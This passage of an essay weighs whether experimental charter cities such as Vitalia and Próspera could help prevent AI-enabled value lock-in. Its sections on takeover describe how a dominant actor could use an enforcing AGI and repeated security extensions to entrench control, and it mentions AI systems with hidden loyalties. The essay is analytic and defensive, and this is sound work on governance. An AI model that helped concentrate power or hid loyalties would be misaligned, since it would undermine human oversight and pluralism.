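The clearest moral experiment may be Vitalia, a temporary settlement on the Honduran island of Roatán. *Cyber Secessionists* (Butler, 2025) describes how it catered to American medical tourists avoiding US drug regulation, under the motto "We're here to make death optional". Its founders acted on the beliefs that ageing is an evil to defeat and that adults may take medical risks their governments forbid. Many people reject both beliefs, but Vitalia is still at the libertarian end of MacAskill's range.

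The experiments are narrow because investors in a new city usually make their money from rising land values, so they need businesses and residents who can pay. A commune that abolished rent would earn them nothing. They are also already taking a large political risk and have little reason to add the risk of an untested social system. Lutter doesn't want ideological variety either. In Cato Unbound's *Reply to Moser on Innovative Governance* (2018), he says he wants better government in the real world, and he blames utopianism for much of the failure of libertarian projects.

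Other funders could pay for different kinds of cities. An opinion writer in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore urges progressives to found cities that have participatory assemblies and treat housing as a right. The writer adds that people around the world have already tried such tools. If so, studying them may not require a new city.

### Are the experiments necessary?

Johnson thinks the world doesn't need experimental cities to learn how to live, and he questions whether Marxism, for example, needs another try. He finds it wrong to use cities "where actual human beings live" as laboratories, and he argues that comparative politics, the study of how different governments develop and perform, already supplies the evidence. He draws on the political scientist Francis Fukuyama to argue that the most successful societies combine a capable state, the rule of law and accountable government,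 and says this has been clear for a long time.

Existing places can teach a lot. Between 1988 and 1996, Brazil created more than 1,300 municipalities, mostly from districts that had lacked any political autonomy. The American Economic Association's *Devolving power to local governments* (2026) summarises research which found that greater autonomy brought these communities lasting economic gains. Brazil did this without having to build a city, and in ten times as many places as the 126-city experiment would need.

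Johnson's argument is weaker for systems that nobody has tried in a comparable form. Most systems in the historical record are ones that someone had the power to impose. Marxist governments ruled whole countries and often stopped people from leaving, so their failures don't show how a Marxist city would fare if its residents were free to leave, though it might well fail too.

Moser objects to who is building these cities. She observes that the American enthusiasts have mostly failed, while authoritarian states and large corporations finish their projects. She describes environmental disasters, disregard for indigenous land and governments that aren't accountable to the public. One of her examples is Forest City, a development for 700,000 people that a Chinese company was building on artificial islands off Malaysia. Schukraft and Bernard hadn't checked her charges and thought that some concerned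 projects other than charter cities. But several advocates told them that autocracies might be easier hosts, because autocrats face fewer constitutional limits and stay in power longer. Besides the ethical problem, this could make it harder to learn from the experiments, since a government that can silence residents can hide failures.

Lutter accepts many of these risks, but he answers Moser that the alternative to a charter city is "rarely liberal democracy", and that it is fairer to compare the city with the dictatorship or weak state that people would otherwise live under. That seems right for someone deciding whether to move there, but it is less convincing for the country as a whole. Allen and Ge (2026), in *Fragmenting Commercial Governance*, studied more than 500 zones across Africa and found that countries with a weaker rule of law build more of them and give private bodies more say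 in running them. They suggest that zones may reduce leaders' incentive to reform the rest of the country, which could help preserve the bad government that makes a zone look attractive.

### Consent and exit

The natural reply to Johnson is that migration would be free, so residents would choose to enter and could leave. The option to leave can also help those who stay. The economist Albert Hirschman, whom Cato Unbound quotes, argued that complaints work better when people can threaten to leave. The free migration reply is a good answer for an adult with savings and somewhere else to go.

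Children make neither choice. They can't leave without their parents, and by the time they can, the city has shaped what they want and what they know of the alternatives. Some of this is true of any upbringing, and few people think parents should avoid unusual communities altogether. But an experimental city would at least have to teach children about life outside and give them qualifications that employers elsewhere accept, which a community trying to keep a distinctive culture alive might resist.

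Poor residents can usually enter a charter city more easily than they can leave. The right to leave is of little use to someone who has spent everything on the move, or whose home and job both depend on the developer. Schukraft and Bernard also expect critics to say that rich investors are testing policies on poor people that the investors' own countries would never allow. Refusing to build the city might leave those people worse off, so poverty alone doesn't make their consent worthless. Their consent would be more credible if a fund paid for anyone's journey out and residents had a guaranteed right to return home.

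Requiring consent only from people who enter a city does nothing for its neighbours, as the residents of Crawfish Rock found. Slobodian (2023) describes Romer's original plan, in which national leaders gave the consent, as "colonialism by consent". Neighbours may still benefit materially. Abagna, Hornok and Mulyukova (2025), in *How Special Economic Zones promote household wealth in Africa*, studied households in ten countries and found that those within ten kilometres of a new zone became wealthier, including families who had lived there before it opened. They found no sign that zones drove local people out, and no significant fall in land ownership.

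This is evidence against the idea that zones generally dispossess the people around them. But it is an average, and people can gain materially and still object to a new government next door. A binding local vote before the city opened would give neighbours something like the choice that residents get. It would also let them block the experiment, which is a greater risk for the founders of a Marxist or anarchist city than for the founders of a business park.

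## Would a world of diverse cities prevent AI lock-in?

Suppose founders build the Marxist, environmentalist and anarchist cities, and their host states leave them alone. To affect an AI lock-in, the cities would still have to last until AGI arrives, and their values would have to reach the people who build or govern it. After that, no single actor could be allowed enough power to override those values.

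Even if diverse cities lasted, they might not prevent lock-in. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define global value lock-in by the values of powerful actors. Before lock-in, those actors might end up with many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are unlikely to adopt any from outside it. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill, who now works at the research nonprofit Forethought, calls this the best definition he knows. By this definition, a world with a thousand thriving communes could still be locked in if the communes had no say over the AI systems that ran everything else.

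Getting the people who build AI to adopt a city's values may be harder than keeping the city running. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he expects people to hand more and more decisions to AI systems. He said that "a handful of AI companies" currently decide how those systems use their discretion, and that even at the leading companies, only a few people are responsible for this. A charter city would have to persuade some of those people or become a customer the companies wanted to please. Working at one of the companies would probably give someone more influence over these decisions than founding a city.

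### If one actor takes control

MacAskill now describes how a dominant company, state or alliance could fix a constitution in place. Its leaders would train an AGI to enforce the constitution and give the AGI authority over military and police robots. They would regularly reload the original AGI to check that later versions had not drifted. He compares reloading it to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

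The leaders wouldn't need permanent control at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that is secure for ten years, uses them to secure the next twenty, and uses those to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Ten steps would cover about 10,000 years, and twenty would cover about ten million. If each step had a 95% chance of success, the government would have a 60% chance of completing ten steps and a 36% chance of completing twenty. These figures assume that the chance of success wouldn't fall as the periods grew longer.

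A charter city could do almost nothing about this. It would have no army, its host state probably couldn't resist either, and rulers with that much AI wouldn't need its workers or its trade. They might still leave it alone, because they would be so rich that they would lose nothing by tolerating it. But the city would then depend on their permission, as Próspera depends on the permission of Honduras, and unlike Próspera's investors, it couldn't wait for an election to change the government.

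An experimental society could matter in a takeover if the side that took control had already adopted its ideas. MacAskill's example is the United States. If it wins the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and builds liberal ideas into lasting institutions, its founders will have shaped the distant future because their country had 250 years to become a superpower.

### If several powers bargain

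Small groups have better prospects if no single actor wins, because they can make deals with larger groups, as Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill explain in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Suppose most people want a comfortable, familiar utopia, while a minority wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Such deals work best between groups that want different things. For example, two religions that want the same resources to worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

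This makes diversity valuable even if nobody learns from it, because a view that nobody holds can't be part of the deal. Moorhouse and MacAskill hope that some people will come to hold the right moral view and act on it. They could be perhaps as few as one in a million of the world's people, which is about 8,000, or one small charter city.

But the essay weights people by their power, and the city would do much worse on that measure. Once AI can do all work, labour gives people no leverage. MacAskill writes in Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* that those who can spend the most on computing will have the greatest cognitive abilities. A town of 8,000 with no data centres and little capital would have far less than a millionth of the world's power.

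A bargain's outcome also depends on what each side can do without an agreement. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would have substantial bargaining power early on, because they hold essential parts of the supply chain for AI chips. A charter city with a chip factory might have some bargaining power too, but its host state could claim most of it.

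The host state would probably also speak for the city. In the post *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill imagines the leading AI country inviting representatives of every country to write a constitution for the world after AGI. Xiomara Castro's government would have been very unlikely to use Honduras's seat to argue for Próspera.

MacAskill considers a world in which military technology makes defence so much easier than attack that even small powers can hold their territory indefinitely. This would help a city that controlled its own defence, but the Honduran constitution kept the zones under national law on defence. A city under that arrangement might remain exposed to its host state even if the host state were safe from its neighbours.

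### If values converge without force

Diverse cities could help most if the danger is that people gradually come to think alike, because countering it wouldn't require defeating anyone. MacAskill describes ways people's views could converge without a dictator. Parents may be able to choose their children's preferences, and most might choose whatever their society currently approves of. Adults may learn to edit their own beliefs, and feel pressure to prove their loyalty by making some of them unshakeable. A city with different customs would contain people who had made other choices, and outsiders could visit and argue with them.

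Such a city would still be vulnerable to pressure. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of the Mormon Church, where polygamy was a defining practice in the nineteenth century. The US government pressed the Church hard to stop, and in 1890 its president announced a revelation against polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. The government changed the community's beliefs without abolishing the community, and a host state could do the same to a charter city.

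AI advisers could make cities more alike even if no government interfered. If anarchists and Marxists ask the same few AI systems for advice on political and personal problems, their opinions may converge even if their cities keep different laws. A city could adapt a model to its own outlook, but its leaders could then use the model to keep criticism out.

Moorhouse and MacAskill don't expect people who reflect freely to converge on the same moral view. They argue that people agree now partly because they have done so little thinking. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. With AI to help them reflect, people might disagree much more than they do now. If so, the world won't need special cities to produce a variety of opinions. The cities would be useful mainly if conformity set in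 before people had reflected.

### Can the cities be ready in time?

The 2022 book allowed plenty of time for experiments, but half a century no longer looks like a sensible period to plan for. Schliesser quotes the book's estimate that the chance of AGI within fifty years was "no lower than 10%". By August 2025, MacAskill was citing the forecasting site Metaculus's forecast of a 77% chance by 2045 and 90% by 2100, on one definition of AGI. In late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person at least a day, and AI does a growing share of the leading laboratories' own research.

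New cities take a long time. Almost nine years after Honduras certified it, Próspera has perhaps 1,400 jobs and no secure legal status. Shenzhen's policies were spreading to other cities within four years, but they had the national government's support. On Schukraft and Bernard's rough schedule, a city that began planning in 2027 would be ready to be evaluated in about 2050, and the Metaculus forecast puts most of its probability on earlier dates.

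A city can preserve an outlook before its experiment is finished, and lock-in might come years or decades after AGI. AI could also speed up the experiments. Robots might build a city in months, and MacAskill suggests using realistic simulations to compare ways of making collective decisions before a new institution adopts one. But if simulations could predict how a society would turn out, there would be less reason to build it. If they couldn't, people would still have to live in the city for years, and seeing how its unfamiliar rules affect those who grow up under them would take as long as a childhood, even with AI.

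The other possibility is to slow AI development. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill suggests that the leading country could pause its most advanced AI work for a month. Its leaders might then see that they needed another month, and a series of short extensions could add up to a long delay. A reader replied that a series of temporary constitutions, each lasting longer than the one before, might instead be a gradual slide into lock-in. The reader also doubted that reflection reinforces itself as power does, because rulers' motives for keeping power stay constant while the motives of people who are reflecting may change. Even if repeated pauses work, charter cities would depend on the delay and would do very little to bring it about.

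### Hanson on takeover and evolution

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson objects that MacAskill fails to distinguish between a takeover by an immortal power with stable values and an evolutionary process in which nobody takes over and competition gradually makes the "fittest" values the most common. Hanson thinks a takeover would require something like a single AI suddenly pulling ahead of everyone else, which he considers unlikely.

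Hanson worries more about MacAskill's remedies, because an authority strong enough to stop countries from outgrowing one another, or to hold the world in a long reflection, could impose one set of values. Competition might also make values converge eventually, but Hanson guesses that they would converge much faster under a central regulator. Since he endorses policy and institutional experiments, he could accept the charter cities but reject the regulator above them, in which case the cities would have to compete.

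MacAskill's later work partly answers this. *Persistent Path-Dependence* treats concentrated power, AGI-enforced treaties and stable military stalemates as separate mechanisms for lock-in, and the last two don't require one AI to leap ahead. He could add that free competition wouldn't protect the cities he cares about. An anarchist commune with slow growth and few children might die out however good its values were. But Hanson's point about central power still applies to any plan that needs someone to restrain the strongest countries.

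### Schliesser on institutions

Eric Schliesser thinks MacAskill blames technology too much for lock-in and gives too little attention to institutions. Writing let some ideas last for thousands of years, but it also led to a great many new ones. Technology doesn't inevitably make values more uniform, so Schliesser wants people who fear rigidity to study "the practices and institutions that prevent empire" and keep cultures diverse.

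He offers some leads but no detailed plan. Max Weber attributed pluralism to an advanced division of labour. Plato and al-Farabi seem to have attributed it to the variety of human passions, which flourishes in democracies with free speech and no uniform education. If they were right, defending a free press and many kinds of school would do more for pluralism than building new towns, and it could start now in places where billions already live.

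Free speech, migration and charter cities are all institutional proposals, as MacAskill could reply, but he says little in the book about how any of them would survive a hostile power. A better reply is that he has since written a good deal about institutions, though this concedes much of Schliesser's point.

Schliesser also complains that longtermists presume to legislate for humanity without anyone's consent. In a later post, he predicts that people will resist if longtermists' plans offend their consciences. Charter cities do better on consent than global treaties, at least for the adults who choose to move there.

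### MacAskill's position since 2022

MacAskill's focus has shifted towards who will hold power over AI. By 2025, when he returned to the 80,000 Hours podcast, he was working mainly on AGI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists power concentration and value lock-in as separate challenges. It argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, and with it a rapid succession of decisions that would be hard to reverse.

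"Viatopia" is the successor to the morally exploratory world. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, describes it as plausibly a society with very little existential risk, where many moral points of view can flourish and many futures remain possible. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) adds that better arguments should win out over time, and that the arrangement should be stable enough to resist being overturned. This is close to what MacAskill wanted in 2022, but charter cities don't appear in the main text of *Viatopia* or of the 2025 essays on persistence, on compromise and on practical measures.

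He has also become more hopeful about compromise. In *What We Owe the Future*, he thought that if humanity survived, the expected value of its future was less than 1% of what it could be. *Convergence and Compromise* raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%. He now hopes trade between people with different values will achieve much of what he had hoped moral progress would. Trade needs several parties with something to offer, so concentrated power threatens it even if the people in charge mean well.

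### More direct hedges

*How to Make the Future Better* collects practical measures without ranking them. MacAskill warns in it that he hasn't vetted them deeply and that some may do harm. He lists six high-priority areas for Forethought: preventing autocracy after AGI, governing superintelligence projects, governing deep space, shaping AI's values and character, AI rights, and AI that improves reasoning and coordination.

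Several of the measures would make it harder for one group to seize control. Governments could buy military AI from more than one supplier. Developers could train systems to refuse to help with a coup and test them for hidden loyalties. Allied countries could make more of the advanced chips. Limits on claiming resources in space would also help, because the sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and whoever captured that energy first could outgrow everyone else without a war.

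To avoid irreversible choices, MacAskill wants major new laws and institutions to expire unless someone renews them. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years, and Intelsat, a satellite project founded in the 1960s under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Charter cities need almost the opposite. Próspera's investors, for example, are demanding fifty years of fixed rules.

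The table gives a rough judgement of where each measure would help.

| Measure | One actor takes control | Several powers bargain | Values converge without force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against AI-assisted coups | Strong help | Keep more parties in the bargain | Little |
| Chip-making in more countries | Helps before a lead becomes decisive | Gives smaller countries leverage | Little |
| Limits on claiming space resources | Close one route to dominance | Leave more to negotiate over | Little |
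| Laws that expire | Fail if the dominant actor ignores them | Strong help | Keep laws open to change, but not opinions |
| Short, renewable AI pauses | Help if the leader agrees | Buy time to negotiate | Buy time to reflect |
| AI that helps people reflect | Helps only if rulers listen | Makes deals easier to find | Strong help |
| Charter cities | Almost none | Little, unless a city controls something scarce | Some help |

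AI that helps people reflect is the closest alternative to charter cities, because both mainly counter gradual conformity. It could quickly reach hundreds of millions of people, whereas a city reaches its residents and whoever pays attention to them. But it also gives the few people who design AI characters more influence over everyone's values. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that AI shouldn't promote a particular moral theory, only broad aims that nearly everyone shares. People who doubt that companies will respect that limit have a reason to want communities that think for themselves.

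### The cost of diversity

Dividing decisions among many people can lead to worse results. MacAskill considers a model in which the value of the future is the product of how well humanity handles several challenges, so failing any one of them makes the future worthless. If five independent groups each handle one challenge and each has a 50% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is about 3%. A single ruler with a 40% chance of getting everything right would do far better. MacAskill still generally favours spreading power, partly because people are bad at judging whether they or others deserve it.

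Charter cities avoid some of this problem because each city would face all five challenges itself. If twenty independent cities each had a 3% chance of handling them all well, there would be a 47% chance that at least one did. Other cities could then copy it if they could identify it. This works for matters a city can settle alone, such as who owns its workplaces, but not for the ownership of other star systems.

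Having many independent actors is dangerous when one failure harms everybody. If each actor able to build a catastrophic AI had a 2% chance of doing so recklessly, the risk would be about 6% with three actors and 64% with fifty. Rivalry might also raise each actor's 2% chance. MacAskill acknowledges that some of his own proposals for spreading power could feed an international arms race. Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry about threats. For example, a ruthless rival could extort a group that cares deeply about animals by threatening to mistreat them.

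Most charter cities wouldn't have enough computing power to count among the fifty. Some could still add to the danger by hosting developers who want to escape safety rules elsewhere, much as Próspera lets firms choose their own regulation. MacAskill points out that safety regulation probably needs international agreement, because otherwise it penalises the countries that comply. Cities that wanted to resist a dominant power would need far more computing power than it takes to count among the fifty, and acquiring it would make them competitors in the race.
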